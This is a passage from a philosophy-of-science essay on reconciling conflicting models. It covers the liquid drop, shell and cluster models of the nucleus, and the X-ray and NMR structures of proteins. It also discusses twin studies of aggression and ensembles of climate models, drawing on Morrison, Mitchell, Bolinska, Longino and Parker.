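According to *The Meitner-Frisch Interpretation of Nuclear Fission*, George Gamow invented the liquid drop model in 1928, although many physicists credit Niels Bohr. The model describes the nucleus as a drop of incompressible fluid. Two nucleons attract each other strongly when they are one or two femtometres apart (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres), repel each other when much closer, and hardly affect each other at larger distances. So a nucleon, like a molecule in a liquid, interacts mainly with its neighbours. Nuclei of all sizes have nearly the same density, so a nucleus of A nucleons has a radius of about 1.2 × A^(1/3) femtometres.

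The binding energy of a nucleus is the energy someone would need to pull all its nucleons apart. Physicists find it by weighing the nucleus, which has slightly less mass than its nucleons have separately. In the 1930s Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker and Hans Bethe worked out what is now called the semi-empirical mass formula, which gives the binding energy B of a nucleus with Z protons and N neutrons:

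B = 15.75 A − 17.80 A^(2/3) − 0.7103 Z²/A^(1/3) − 23.7 (N − Z)²/A ± 12/√A

The energies are in millions of electronvolts (MeV). Möller (2023), in *The most important theoretical developments leading to the current understanding*, quotes the surface and Coulomb coefficients (17.80 and 0.7103), and textbooks commonly pair them with values close to the others. For lead-208, which has 82 protons and 126 neutrons, the terms are:

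| Term | Reason for it | Lead-208 (MeV) |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Each nucleon attracts only its neighbours, so the energy grows in proportion to A. | +3,276.0 |
| Surface | Nucleons at the surface have fewer neighbours. | −624.9 |
| Coulomb | Protons repel each other electrically. | −806.1 |
| Symmetry | An excess of neutrons over protons costs energy. | −220.6 |
| Pairing | Nucleons of the same kind pair up, which helps when Z and N are both even and hurts when both are odd. | +0.8 |
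| Total | | 1,625.2 |

The measured value is 1,636.4 MeV, so the formula is wrong by only 0.7 per cent.

Physicists can check the Coulomb coefficient without relying on the fit to nuclear masses. They measure the sizes of nuclei by scattering electrons off them, and an evenly charged ball with the radius given above would have a coefficient of 0.72. Fitting the formula to the measured masses gives 0.71. This agreement makes it much less likely that the formula works only because it is flexible, or through the kind of luck Drude had with metals.

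The model's greatest success was explaining fission. In the winter of 1938–39, chemists established that uranium bombarded with neutrons produces barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch proposed that the nucleus stretches like a drop and divides in two. If uranium-236 splits into equal halves, the two drops have more total surface than the original, which requires 177 MeV. But their protons are farther apart, which releases 360 MeV, for a net release of about 183 MeV. Frisch measured the high energies of the fragments a few weeks later.

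The surface and Coulomb terms also limit how many elements can exist. Stretching a spherical drop slightly raises its surface energy and lowers its Coulomb energy, and the drop is stable against this stretching only if Z²/(50.13 A) is less than 1. Möller gives values of 0.645 for lead-208, 0.792 for a nucleus with 100 protons and 1.006 for one with 130.

### Shells and magic numbers

The formula's result for lead-208 is 11 MeV too low. That error alone proves little, because raising the first coefficient from 15.75 to 15.80 would add 10 MeV. The pattern of errors is better evidence. Möller reports that the errors grow as nuclei approach certain "magic" numbers of protons or neutrons, which are 2, 8, 20, 28, 50 and 82, and 126 for neutrons. Lead-208 has magic numbers of both. Removing one neutron from it takes 7.4 MeV, but removing one from lead-209, which has one neutron more than the magic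 number, takes only 3.9 MeV. The formula gives 7.0 and 5.2, and no small change to its coefficients would reproduce such a sharp drop.

The shell model accounts for the magic numbers. Its basic assumption, as Inglis describes it in *Nuclear Models*, is that each nucleon moves independently in a potential well, a region of low energy that the whole nucleus creates. Quantum mechanics allows only certain energies in the well, and the Pauli principle forbids two nucleons of the same kind from occupying the same state. The states form groups called shells, separated by energy gaps. A nucleus whose nucleons exactly fill the shells below a gap is especially stable.

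In a simple bowl-shaped well, the shells hold 2, 6, 12, 20, 30 and 42 nucleons of each kind, so the magic numbers should be 2, 8, 20, 40, 70 and 112. Only the first three are right. Around 1949 Maria Goeppert Mayer and, independently, Hans Jensen and his colleagues solved the problem by assuming that a nucleon has much less energy when its spin and its orbit have the same direction than when they are opposed. This lowers one group of states from each of the higher shells into the gap below. The groups hold 8, 10, 12 and 14 nucleons, which gives the observed numbers:

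- 20 + 8 = 28
- 40 + 10 = 50
- 70 + 12 = 82
- 112 + 14 = 126

The model also correctly predicts the spins of many nuclei with an odd number of nucleons, which the drop model does not predict. But Mayer noted that it gives the wrong spin for sodium-23 and manganese-55. Many nuclei are also far from spherical, which would not be expected from a round well, and adding up the energies of the occupied states gives poor results for total binding energies.

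### Clusters of helium nuclei

In the cluster model, nucleons gather into smaller groups inside the nucleus, usually helium-4 nuclei, which consist of two protons and two neutrons. Carbon-12 is then a group of three helium nuclei. The binding energy of helium-4 is 28.3 MeV and that of carbon-12 is 92.2 MeV. Three separate helium nuclei account for 84.9 MeV, or 92 per cent of carbon's binding energy, and only 7.3 MeV holds them together. Beryllium-8 would consist of two helium nuclei, but its binding energy is slightly less than their combined binding energy, so it splits into them almost at once.

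The model's best-known success is its description of an excited state of carbon-12, which Fred Hoyle predicted in 1953 because stars could not otherwise have made as much carbon as there is. Experimenters found the state at 7.65 MeV, just above the energy at which carbon can break into three helium nuclei, and physicists usually picture it as three such nuclei loosely held together. Simple shell-model calculations put its energy much too high. Massimi mentions that scientists need the cluster model to study how elements form.

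The model of the nucleus as a cluster of helium nuclei is much less useful for heavy nuclei. Lead-208 has enough protons for 41 helium nuclei, with 44 neutrons left over. The binding energy of those 41 helium nuclei would account for only 1,160 MeV of lead-208's total of 1,636 MeV.

### Morrison's argument

Morrison accepted that some conflicting models are harmless, and gave models of turbulence as an example. An engineer designing a water pipe may average out the swirls and assume one steady speed at each point. Another may calculate the large swirls and approximate only the small ones, so that the speed at each point keeps changing. Taken literally, the two models conflict. But both start from the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard theory of how fluids flow, so engineers can use that theory to work out what each model leaves out. They can also average the changing speeds over time and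 compare them with the steady ones.

She thought that nuclear models were different. Her argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, runs roughly as follows:

1. The various models all describe the same nucleus, not different parts of it.
2. They ascribe incompatible basic properties to it. In the drop model the nucleons are strongly coupled and the nucleus is a classical object. In the shell model the nucleons are nearly independent and the nucleus is a quantum object.
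3. Physicists cannot build up a fuller picture by adding the models together, because each accounts for only some of the evidence and has internal problems of its own.
4. So the predictive success of a nuclear model is not a reason to think that the nucleus is as the model describes it.

Giere could answer that the nucleus is classical from the perspective of the drop model and quantum from that of the shell model. Morrison replied that physicists know the nucleus is a quantum object, so the drop model is wrong about it, however useful it may be. The shell model is right on this point but does not always predict well. Morrison concluded that in this case perspectivism is "simply a re-branded version of instrumentalism".

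The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Morrison assumes the nucleus has definite properties whichever model one uses, and that Giere would probably not grant this. But denying this assumption leads to the same difficulty as Chang's view of water, and most realists will side with Morrison here.

Her example is also a problem for Chakravartty's proposal that incompatible models describe how a thing behaves in different circumstances. The binding energy of lead-208 is a single quantity belonging to one nucleus in its ordinary state. The liquid drop model accounts for most of it and the shell model for the rest, so both apply in the same circumstances.

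The second premise, however, exaggerates the conflict. Gamow imagined a classical drop, but the formula that made the model successful includes quantum effects. Its symmetry term, which reduces the binding energy of lead-208 by more than 200 MeV, has no counterpart in a drop of water. The term arises largely because the Pauli principle forces extra neutrons into states of higher energy. The formula's pairing term also describes a quantum effect.

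Nucleons move almost independently inside a nucleus despite the strong force between them. When two molecules in a liquid collide, they scatter in new directions. Two nucleons deep inside a nucleus usually cannot, because other nucleons already occupy the states they would scatter into, and the Pauli principle forbids identical nucleons from sharing a state.

When physicists fire electrons at a nucleus and knock out single protons, they find the protons in the expected orbits, but only about two-thirds as often as the simplest shell model predicts, because the nucleons influence one another. Describing the nucleons as either "nearly independent" or "strongly coupled" is therefore an exaggeration. Stroberg reports that experiments in which a deuteron (a proton bound to a neutron) picks up a proton from the nucleus agree to some extent with the electron results, and that puzzles remain with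 other methods.

### How Strutinsky joined the drop and the shells

Physicists had begun to combine the two models long before 2011. In the 1930s Bethe and Robert Bacher noticed that oxygen-16, which has eight protons and eight neutrons, has more binding energy than the formula predicts, and suggested that shells were the reason. In the 1950s Władysław Świątecki subtracted the drop model's masses from the measured ones and treated the difference as the effect of shells. This explained why the half-lives of nuclei that split spontaneously vary so irregularly. But the method required a measured mass, so it did not work for nuclei that nobody had made.

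Adding up the energies of the nucleons in the shell model does not give the answer either. Each nucleon's energy includes its attraction to all the others, so the sum counts every attraction twice. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Vilen Strutinsky found a way round this:

1. Choose a shape for the nucleus, calculate the energy levels in a well of that shape, and add up the energies of the nucleons that fill them.
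2. Spread the levels out evenly, so that the bunches and gaps disappear, and add up the energies again.
3. Subtract the second sum from the first. The double counting is nearly the same in both and mostly cancels, which leaves the effect of the gaps.
4. Add this difference to the drop model's energy for the same shape.

The correction increases the binding energy when the nucleons exactly fill the levels below a large gap, as they do in lead-208, and reduces it when a shell is about half full. Physicists can calculate it for any number of protons and neutrons and any nuclear shape. The procedure resembles Brown and Priest's method of reasoning from contradictory assumptions, since only one quantity passes from the shell model to the drop model. But here physicists have a reason for using only that quantity, because the rest of the sum has large, known errors.

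Möller describes several tests of the method. He and Ray Nix used it to calculate the masses of thousands of nuclei, in a table published in 1981. Experimenters then reported masses that had not been used in the fit. The typical error in the calculated masses was 1.1 MeV for six isotopes of rubidium, 0.58 MeV for seven of caesium and 0.48 MeV for ten of francium.

The table also listed a calculated extra binding of about 6 MeV for a non-spherical nucleus with 108 protons and 162 neutrons. This was surprising because physicists had expected very heavy nuclei to be unstable except for a region of spherical ones near 114 protons and 184 neutrons. Fifteen years later, experimenters who followed the decay of copernicium-277 saw a kink in the released energies at the calculated point.

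The most interesting test concerns the link between the two halves of the method. Physicists adjusted the shape of the shell model's well to fit the energy levels of non-spherical nuclei. Möller and his colleagues later calculated masses with the old well and the new one, changing nothing else. The new well reduced the error in the calculated masses by 14.4 per cent. If the shell model were only a device for calculating levels, there would be no reason to expect a better fit to the levels to improve the calculated masses.

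Morrison knew of such hybrids and counted them as one more group among the many nuclear models. That is partly fair, because the method still has adjustable coefficients and assumes both the drop and the well. It can't explain why nucleons, given how they attract each other, should behave partly like a fluid and partly like independent particles. But it refutes the third premise for these two models, since physicists added them together and could then predict things that neither model could predict alone.

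### Calculations that start from the forces between nucleons

Stronger evidence comes from *ab initio* calculations, which start from nucleons and the forces between them. Physicists would like to derive these forces from quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the quarks inside nucleons, but its equations are extremely hard to solve at low energies. They instead use chiral effective field theory, which ranks the forces allowed by the symmetries of quantum chromodynamics in order of importance, and they fit its constants to measurements. Some of the forces act among three nucleons at once and are not sums of forces between pairs.

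*Multiscale physics of atomic nuclei from first principles* (Sun, Ekström and colleagues, 2024) addresses one reason such calculations are difficult. A medium-sized nucleus has about 8 MeV of binding energy per nucleon, but a non-spherical nucleus rotates at much lower energies. In magnesium-34, the lowest rotational energy is 0.26 per cent of the total binding energy. Earlier calculations typically described one scale accurately but not the other. One included three-nucleon forces but did not reproduce how strongly rotating nuclei emit gamma rays, and others accounted for only part of the binding energy.

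The calculation began with nucleons moving independently in a stretched average potential well, much as in the shell model. It then let pairs of nucleons jump together into empty states, which recovers about 90 per cent of the energy that the starting point misses. Adding triples brings this to about 99 per cent. The last step combined copies of the stretched nucleus pointing in every direction, because a real nucleus in its lowest state has no preferred direction, and this yields the energies of rotation.

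For the isotopes neon-20 to neon-30, the calculations reproduced the available data on rotation and the associated gamma rays within the estimated errors. Neon-30 has 10 protons and 20 neutrons. Because 20 is a magic number, the traditional shell model predicts a spherical nucleus, but the calculations gave coexisting spherical and stretched shapes, which implies that 20 is no longer magic in neon-30. They predicted strongly stretched shapes for neon-32 and neon-34. When the paper appeared, nobody had observed the coexisting shapes in neon-30 or measured the strength of the gamma-ray transitions in the two heavier isotopes, so these remained predictions.

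Sun and colleagues also asked which parts of the nuclear force make a nucleus non-spherical. They built a fast approximation to their calculation and ran it for millions of sets of values of the force's constants. One short-range force between pairs of nucleons and one constant governing how nucleons interact with pions (light particles that carry part of the force) strongly affected the shape. The drop model describes stretching as a change in the surface, and the shell model describes it in terms of orbits, but neither connects it to particular features of the force.

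Cao, Jiao and Hu (2026), in *Ab Initio Emergence and Collapse of Nuclear Collectivity near N=Z=40*, applied the same set of forces to six heavier nuclei. Krypton-72, strontium-76, zirconium-80, molybdenum-84 and ruthenium-88 have equal numbers of protons and neutrons, and molybdenum-86 has two extra neutrons. They first transformed the forces mathematically to separate a core of 28 protons and 28 neutrons from the outer nucleons. They then built states of many different shapes for the outer nucleons and calculated which mixture of these states has the lowest energy.

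Zirconium-80 is the most instructive case because it is strongly stretched even though it has 40 protons and 40 neutrons. Forty would be a magic number in a simple bowl-shaped well, and a gap remains there even after the spin correction. Physicists measure the stretching by the strength of the gamma-ray transition from the nucleus's first excited state to its lowest state. Stroberg's formula gives a strength of about 20 in the usual units if a single nucleon were responsible. The measured value is 1,910, with an uncertainty of 180, so many nucleons must be acting together. Cao and colleagues calculated 2,137 without the artificial electric charges that shell-model calculations normally assign to nucleons to get such strengths right.

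They found that the gap at 40 stays open, so its disappearance cannot explain the nucleus's stretched shape. The important change is that two groups of states above the gap move closer together near strontium-76 and zirconium-80. This lets nucleons spread over both groups in a way that favours a stretched shape. To test this explanation, they repeated the calculation for zirconium-80 without letting nucleons occupy the higher group. The nucleus became almost spherical, and the strength of the transition fell from 2,137 to 13.8. As they point out, this restriction removes every effect of nucleons in those states, so the test does not isolate one mechanism.

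The calculation underestimates the strength of the transition in strontium-76, and Cao and colleagues could not separate errors caused by the forces from errors caused by their approximations. It also excludes some shapes, including a tetrahedral one that other physicists have proposed for zirconium-80.

The calculated binding energies are within 0.8 per cent of the measured ones, and within 0.6 per cent for zirconium-80. The mass formula is at least as accurate for zirconium-80, giving about 667 MeV, but physicists fitted its coefficients to the masses of a great many nuclei. They fitted the constants in the *ab initio* forces to data on systems of no more than four nucleons. The *ab initio* calculation is valuable because these forces also give the mass, shape and gamma rays of a nucleus with eighty nucleons.

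### How much of each model is left

These calculations explain why the drop and shell models succeed and where they fail, much as the particle model does for the continuum model of water:

| Model | Kept | Corrected | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid drop | Most of the binding energy comes from short-range attraction between neighbours. | The energy also depends on gaps between levels. | The nucleus is a continuous classical fluid. |
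| Shell | Nucleons occupy orbits, with gaps in energy between some of them. | The gaps vary from nucleus to nucleus, and nucleons partly occupy states above them. | Nucleons move independently, in a well that is always round. |
| Cluster | Some light nuclei resemble groups of helium nuclei. | The helium nuclei overlap and exchange nucleons. | Heavy nuclei consist of helium nuclei. |

The correction to the shell model bears on Massimi's dilemma, which concerns essential properties. Her example from the shell model is an arrangement of shells governed by magic numbers, but these numbers are not essential to nuclei. *2N and 3N Tensor Force in the N=34 Shell Evolution* (2026) reports that 8, 20 and 28 stop being magic in some nuclei with many extra neutrons, that new magic numbers such as 14, 16 and 32 appear, and that three-nucleon forces play an important part in these changes.

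The explanation of the magic numbers depends partly on how finely physicists choose to describe the nucleus. They can rewrite the forces to leave out detail below a certain distance, which changes the strength of the interaction between a nucleon's spin and its orbit. In *From spin to pseudospin symmetry* (2025), the familiar magic numbers emerge as the description becomes coarser. Any claim about how much of an energy gap comes from the spin-orbit interaction therefore has to specify the level of detail. This is the narrow sort of perspective that Rueger found in the models of flowing water. The energies that physicists measure do not depend on the level of detail.

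Morrison's conclusion still holds as a criticism of Giere. Strutinsky's method and the calculations from forces reconciled the fluid and shell models by showing that some of what each implies is false. Saying that the nucleus is a fluid from one perspective and a set of shells from another did nothing to reconcile them. Morrison was also right that predictive success does not justify believing a whole model.

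Morrison's stronger claim, that none of the models supports a realistic reading, now looks wrong for the liquid-drop and shell models. Physicists have independent reasons to believe that nucleons are bound mainly by their neighbours and that they occupy orbits, and these two claims are compatible. Morrison seems to have softened her view. Massimi quotes her as writing in 2015 that such models are often best seen as "complementary rather than contradictory".

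The case against her is weaker for clusters. In 2011 Evgeny Epelbaum and his colleagues calculated the Hoyle state of carbon-12 from the forces between nucleons. However, the uncertainty in its total energy was about 3 MeV, and the state lies only 0.4 MeV above the energy of three separate helium nuclei. Ma (2026), in *Frontier Questions and Emerging Directions in Nuclear Science and Technology*, still lists a unified account of shells, clusters and collective motion among the field's main open questions.

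## Combining conflicting models of proteins, behaviour and climate

Physicists could combine the liquid drop and shell models of the nucleus because they had found out which parts of each were false. Combining models is sometimes much easier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) gives the example of radio sources, objects in space that emit radio waves. Astronomers model each puzzling feature of a source separately and then combine the models. Biologists with two conflicting models of a protein usually have to do more work, and researchers who study human behaviour or the climate often can't combine their models at all.

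### Two structures for one protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually between 50 and 2,000 of them, which folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Biologists have two long-established ways of finding the shape:

- In X-ray crystallography, they grow a crystal of the protein and send X-rays through it. The electrons scatter the rays, and the pattern shows where the electrons are, from which biologists work out the positions of the atoms.
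- In nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy, they dissolve the protein, put it in a strong magnet and disturb the atomic nuclei with a radio pulse. The signals as the nuclei recover show which atoms are close together. Biologists then look for structures that fit these distances, and usually publish twenty or more that do.

To compare two structures, researchers lay one over the other, measure the distance between each pair of corresponding atoms, and take the square root of the average squared distance. For a bacterial protein, *Structural and biophysical characterization of Staphylococcus aureus SaMazF* reports differences of 1.0 to 1.6 ångströms between the NMR and crystal structures. Two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 ångströms (0.15 nanometres) apart.

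The difference is much larger for neuronal calcium sensor-1 (NCS-1), a protein that helps nerve cells respond to calcium. In *The Structure of Neuronal Calcium Sensor-1 in Solution*, Bellucci, Corni and colleagues (2013) found that the crystal and NMR structures of its core differ by 4.4 ångströms. In the crystal, the 13-amino-acid tail at the end of the chain lies outside a groove where other proteins normally attach, while in the NMR structure it lies partly inside.

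Both structures were open to doubt. In the crystal, polyethylene glycol, which crystallographers often use to make proteins crystallise, filled the groove and probably kept the tail out. In the NMR experiment, the tail gave very few signals, so its position was uncertain.

Bellucci and colleagues simulated how the protein's atoms move in water at body temperature, once from each starting structure and without the polyethylene glycol. In the simulation that started from the crystal structure, the tail moved into the groove within 20 billionths of a second and stayed there, while the core hardly changed. In the other, the tail settled in the groove early on, and after about 300 billionths of a second the core resembled the crystal's. The average structures at the end differed by only 1.9 ångströms. So the crystal structure was roughly correct for the core, and the NMR structure for the tail.

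Both simulations used approximate formulas for the forces between atoms, so they could have reached the same wrong answer. But Bellucci and colleagues also compared the simulations with the distances from the NMR experiment. The simulation that started from the crystal violated these distances by 1.5 ångströms on average, and the one that started from the NMR structure still violated them by 1.9 ångströms at the end. This suggests that the NMR measurements were sound and that the error in the core arose when researchers turned the measurements into a structure.

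### Mitchell's integrative pluralism

The philosopher Sandra Mitchell and the structural biologist Angela Gronenborn think that biologists will always need to combine X-ray and NMR models of proteins. Their paper *After Fifty Years, Why Are Protein X-ray Crystallographers Still in Business?* (2017) describes several ways of using one method to correct the other. Biologists can use an NMR structure as a first guess when they interpret X-ray data, or use a crystal structure to help build an NMR model. In joint refinement, they look for one structure that fits both sets of data. When the data conflict, they try to trace the difference to a known bias of one method, such as the effect of packing molecules into a crystal.

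In a chapter of *Understanding Perspectivism* (2020), edited by Massimi and McCoy, Mitchell compares joint refinement to using sight and hearing together. People detect an event faster and more reliably with both senses than with either alone, but the senses remain separate. Similarly, joint refinement improves the model of a protein's structure without merging crystallography and NMR into one method.

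Mitchell calls her general position integrative pluralism. She developed it partly from research on how social insects divide work. In one model, workers do different jobs because they differ genetically, and in another because they have learned different things. Each model leaves out the other's cause. To explain the division of work in a real colony, biologists combine whichever causes are at work there, but they keep the separate models because the mixture differs from colony to colony.

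Mitchell applies the same idea to how proteins fold. Physicists look for the shape with the least energy. Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a protein could have some 10¹⁴³ shapes. Trying them one by one would take longer than the age of the universe, yet some proteins fold in milliseconds. Chemists study folding in a test tube, where they can change the temperature and acidity. Cell biologists study it in living cells, where molecules called chaperones hold the first part of a growing chain until the rest is ready. Mitchell argues that none of these approaches can replace the others.

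One of Mitchell and Gronenborn's reasons was that nobody could predict the structure of most proteins from their amino acids by physics alone. In 2020 Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted many structures about as accurately as experiments could. But its success also depended on experiments, because it had learned from about 170,000 known structures, most of them determined by crystallography.

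### Whether both structures can be right

Mitchell and Gronenborn's most controversial example is the protein A2. Crystallographers studied a version without its first 40 amino acids and found that its molecules formed groups of four. *Model Structure of Human APOBEC3G* (2007) used this structure to model A3G, a related protein that helps cells resist HIV, although only 27 per cent of the amino acids matched. An NMR study of the whole A2 protein later found that its molecules were single. Mitchell and Gronenborn concluded that each method had given the right model of its own sample, and that biologists no longer had good reason to assume that A3G resembled the crystal structure.

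Bolinska (2022), in *A Monist Proposal*, objects to concluding too quickly that two conflicting models of a protein are both right, because biologists can misread their data. In the 1990s, Gronenborn and her colleagues re-examined their NMR data on the protein ETS1 because the data conflicted with a crystal structure, and found that they had made a mistake. If they had assumed that each structure was right for its own sample, they would have had no reason to re-examine the data.

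Bolinska also argues that scientists can use one method to correct another only if both measure the same thing. Two thermometers in one bath can correct each other because the bath has only one temperature, an assumption Hasok Chang calls the principle of single value. A thermometer in a different bath cannot correct them. If a protein has the same structure in the crystal and in solution, two conflicting models of that structure cannot both be right. If the structures differ, both models can be right, but they describe different things and so do not conflict.

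She therefore proposes a "modest monism", on which each protein has one correct model in each environment at a given time. Biologists often learn about one environment from another because a change of environment usually has small and predictable effects. When the effects are large, they should ask why. For A2, the missing amino acids are a likely reason, which makes the crystal a poorer guide to A3G but does not count against the NMR structure. Chen (2021), in *Insights into the Structures and Multimeric Status of APOBEC Proteins*, adds that the experiments used different concentrations of salt and protein. The form A2 takes in living cells was still unknown.

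Bolinska's argument is convincing, and the simulations of NCS-1 illustrate it. Researchers could correct the two structures only by assuming that the protein has one normal state in water. Mitchell is right that biologists need several methods, and Bolinska agrees. But when the two NCS-1 structures conflicted, biologists gained knowledge by finding out which one was wrong.

### Why results about behaviour do not add up

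In *Studying Human Behavior* (2013), the philosopher Helen Longino compared several kinds of research on aggression and sexual orientation, including genetics, neurobiology and studies of the social environment. She found that researchers using different approaches divide up the possible causes differently. To measure the causes that interest them, they hold the others fixed, ignore them or lump them together. Longino concluded that adding the results together cannot give a complete account.

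Studies of twins and studies of parents are a good example. Identical twins share practically all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose that the correlation between twins' levels of aggression is 0.5 for identical twins and 0.3 for fraternal twins. The standard formulas then divide the variation in aggression into three parts:

- genes: 2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 40 per cent,
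- the environment that twins share: 2 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 10 per cent,
- everything else, including errors of measurement: 1 − 0.5 = 50 per cent.

Other researchers measure how harshly parents treat their children and compare this with how aggressive the children are, without considering genes. In a hypothetical population, harsh treatment is the only direct cause of aggression, and parents are harsher with babies who inherit a tendency to be difficult. This tendency accounts for 40 per cent of the variation in harshness, differences between families account for 10 per cent, and events in each child's life account for the rest. Researchers studying parents would find that harsh treatment explains 100 per cent of the variation in aggression, while those studying twins would still find that genes explain 40 per cent, giving a total of 140 per cent.

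Neither result is wrong. The genes affect aggression by affecting how parents behave, so both studies count the same chain of causes. In the twin study, harsh treatment counts as genetic when a child's inherited temperament provokes it, as shared environment when a father is harsh to both twins, and as "everything else" when he loses his temper with only one.

Research on sexual orientation has the same problem. A large Swedish twin study from 2010 attributed 34 to 39 per cent of the variation in men's same-sex behaviour to genes, and none to the environment that twins share. In 1991 the neuroscientist Simon LeVay reported that one small region of the brain was more than twice as large in heterosexual men as in homosexual men. This difference cannot be added to the percentages as another cause, because the twin study already divides up all the causes of variation. The region might differ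 because of genes, experience or the men's behaviour.

One objection is that results that don't add up may still be compatible. A single account can explain the imaginary example: genes affect babies' temperaments, temperaments affect parents, and parents affect aggression. Researchers can test such accounts. In 1998 Thomas O'Connor and his colleagues studied adopted children whose birth mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour. These children's adoptive parents treated them more negatively than other adoptive parents treated theirs, which suggests that something the children had inherited provoked this treatment.

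Mitchell also thinks that models of genes, environment and the brain can fit together. She cites work by Avshalom Caspi and Terrie Moffitt, who reported that stressful events were more likely to cause depression in people with a short version of a gene involved in transporting serotonin. But in 2019 Richard Border and his colleagues tested such claims in samples of up to 443,000 people and found no support for them. This is evidence against one combined model, but a better one may still be possible.

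Longino could answer that any combined model still includes only a few of the causes. Researchers also use the word "aggression" for different measurements, such as criminal convictions in one study and parents' reports in another. Her warning against adding results is correct, and so is the objection that the results need not conflict. Each study in the imaginary example gives partial knowledge, as long as nobody reads "40 per cent genetic" as leaving only 60 per cent for parents to influence.

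### Why climate scientists keep conflicting models

To simulate the climate, scientists divide the atmosphere into boxes, typically about 100 kilometres wide, and calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. Most clouds are much smaller than a box, so modellers use rules to estimate their effects. One common kind of rule gives the share of a box that clouds cover from its average relative humidity h:

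cover = 1 − √((1 − h)/(1 − c))

Modellers have to choose c, the humidity at which clouds begin to form. If a box has a humidity of 90 per cent, a model with c set to 80 per cent puts clouds over 29 per cent of it, and a model with c set to 70 per cent puts clouds over 42 per cent. The two models cannot both be right about the same box at the same time. Probably neither is right in general, because real areas with the same average humidity can have different amounts of cloud.

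In 2006 the philosopher Wendy Parker explained why climate scientists don't simply pick the best model. They are unsure how to represent processes such as clouds, and complex models are very hard to rank, since one may be better at rainfall and another at sea ice. So they run many models to find out how much the results depend on their modelling choices. Parker argued that the models compete as descriptions of the climate but are complementary as tools for studying uncertainty about its future.

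Clouds strongly affect the models' most important result, climate sensitivity, which is how much the Earth would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Doubling it reduces the heat that escapes to space by about 3.9 watts per square metre. The planet then warms until the escaping heat has risen by the same amount. If each degree of warming lets an extra 1.3 watts per square metre escape, the Earth warms by 3.9/1.3 = 3 °C. But clouds change as the Earth warms, and their effect makes the 1.3 uncertain by around 0.5 either way. If it is 0.8, the warming is 4.9 °C, and if it is 1.8, the warming is 2.2 °C.

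Modelling centres around the world run the same experiments in a joint project called CMIP. In 2020 Mark Zelinka and his colleagues reported that climate sensitivity in 27 models from its sixth round ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 °C, wider than the previous round's range of 2.1 to 4.7 °C. The average rose from 3.3 to 3.9 °C, mainly because of changes in how the models represented clouds.

### What an average can and cannot correct

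Climate scientists often average the models. In 2008 Thomas Reichler and Junsu Kim compared simulations of today's climate with observations and found that the average was more accurate than almost any single model. There is a simple mathematical reason why averages do well. Suppose that the temperature somewhere is 10 °C and three models give 8, 11 and 14. Their errors are −2, 1 and 4, so their average squared error is (4 + 1 + 16)/3 = 7. The average of the models is 11, which has a squared error of 1. The difference of 6 is exactly the spread of the models, meaning their average squared distance from 11. This is true of any set of numbers:

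squared error of the average = average squared error − spread

Unless all the models give the same number, the squared error of their average is smaller than the average of their squared errors. The average isn't always more accurate than the best model, and here the second model is just as good. But different models are best in different places, so over the whole globe the average usually has a smaller error than any single model.

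Suppose that all three models also share an error of 3 degrees, and give 11, 14 and 17. The average is 14, which is 4 degrees too warm. The spread is still 6, so anyone who looked only at the spread would be as confident as before. Like majority voting among theories, averaging removes only the errors that differ between models.

Climate models share errors. Modelling centres borrow code and ideas from each other, and many of their computers are too slow to simulate the same small-scale processes. In 2011 Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated that the errors of 24 models were only about as varied as those of eight independent models. Several generations of models have also produced far too much rain in a band south of the equator in the Pacific.

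Averaging climate models can also produce a climate that none of them predicts. If one model puts a narrow belt of rain at 5 degrees north and another puts it at 10 degrees north, their average has two belts, each with half the rain.

For such reasons, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change based the estimate of climate sensitivity in its 2021 report on studies of individual processes, the warming since the nineteenth century and evidence about ancient climates, rather than on the models' range or average. Its best estimate was 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C, which made some of the new models look too sensitive. What scientists know from these models therefore depends partly on other evidence. They know that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet substantially, because this happens in every model and has independent support, but they don't know that any one model's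 claims about clouds are true.

### Fagan's relations between models

The philosopher Melinda Fagan, in another chapter of the collection edited by Massimi and McCoy, asks how researchers from different fields could combine their models into one explanation. She sorts the ways in which models can be related by two questions: whether the models connect directly or through something else, and whether they connect through their similarities or their differences. Most of the resulting relations occur in the three cases:

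| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | The models make incompatible claims about the same target. | Two cloud rules applied to the same box of air |
| Simple addition | The claims are joined only by "and". | A2 forms groups of four in one crystal, and single molecules in one solution. |
| Subsumption | A more general model covers the others. | One account of how genes, parents and aggression are connected |
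| Overlap | The models share some features. | The equations for large-scale winds in different climate models |
| Complementarity, like a lock and key | Each model supplies what the other lacks. | The core of NCS-1 from the crystal and its tail from NMR |
| Complementarity, like a photograph and its negative | Each model shows what the other has to hide. | Twin studies lump together parents' actions to isolate genes, and studies of parents ignore genes to distinguish those actions. |

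Fagan points out that whether two models conflict or complement each other can depend on how far researchers have got in building them. The crystal and NMR structures of the protein NCS-1 conflicted at first, and became complementary only after researchers had rejected the crystal structure's position for the tail and the NMR structure's core. Calling them complementary from the start would have hidden these errors.

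Overlap can also be misleading. Scientists may take a feature shared by many models to be right, but in climate models it is sometimes a shared mistake. Subsumption is more helpful when people can use the general model, as with the imaginary family. Physicists have equations that cover the air in every cloud, but no computer can solve them for the whole atmosphere in enough detail to replace the cloud rules.

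### Chang's case for keeping several systems

Chang thinks that scientists should often keep conflicting systems even when nobody can combine them. A system, in his sense, is a set of activities, such as experiments and calculations, that people carry out together for some purpose. In *Is Water H₂O?* (2012) he argues that keeping several systems reduces the risk of relying on the wrong one, serves different aims, and allows the systems to compete with or borrow from each other. His example of combining systems is satellite navigation, which uses Newton's mechanics for the satellites' orbits, quantum physics for their clocks and relativity for correcting the clocks.

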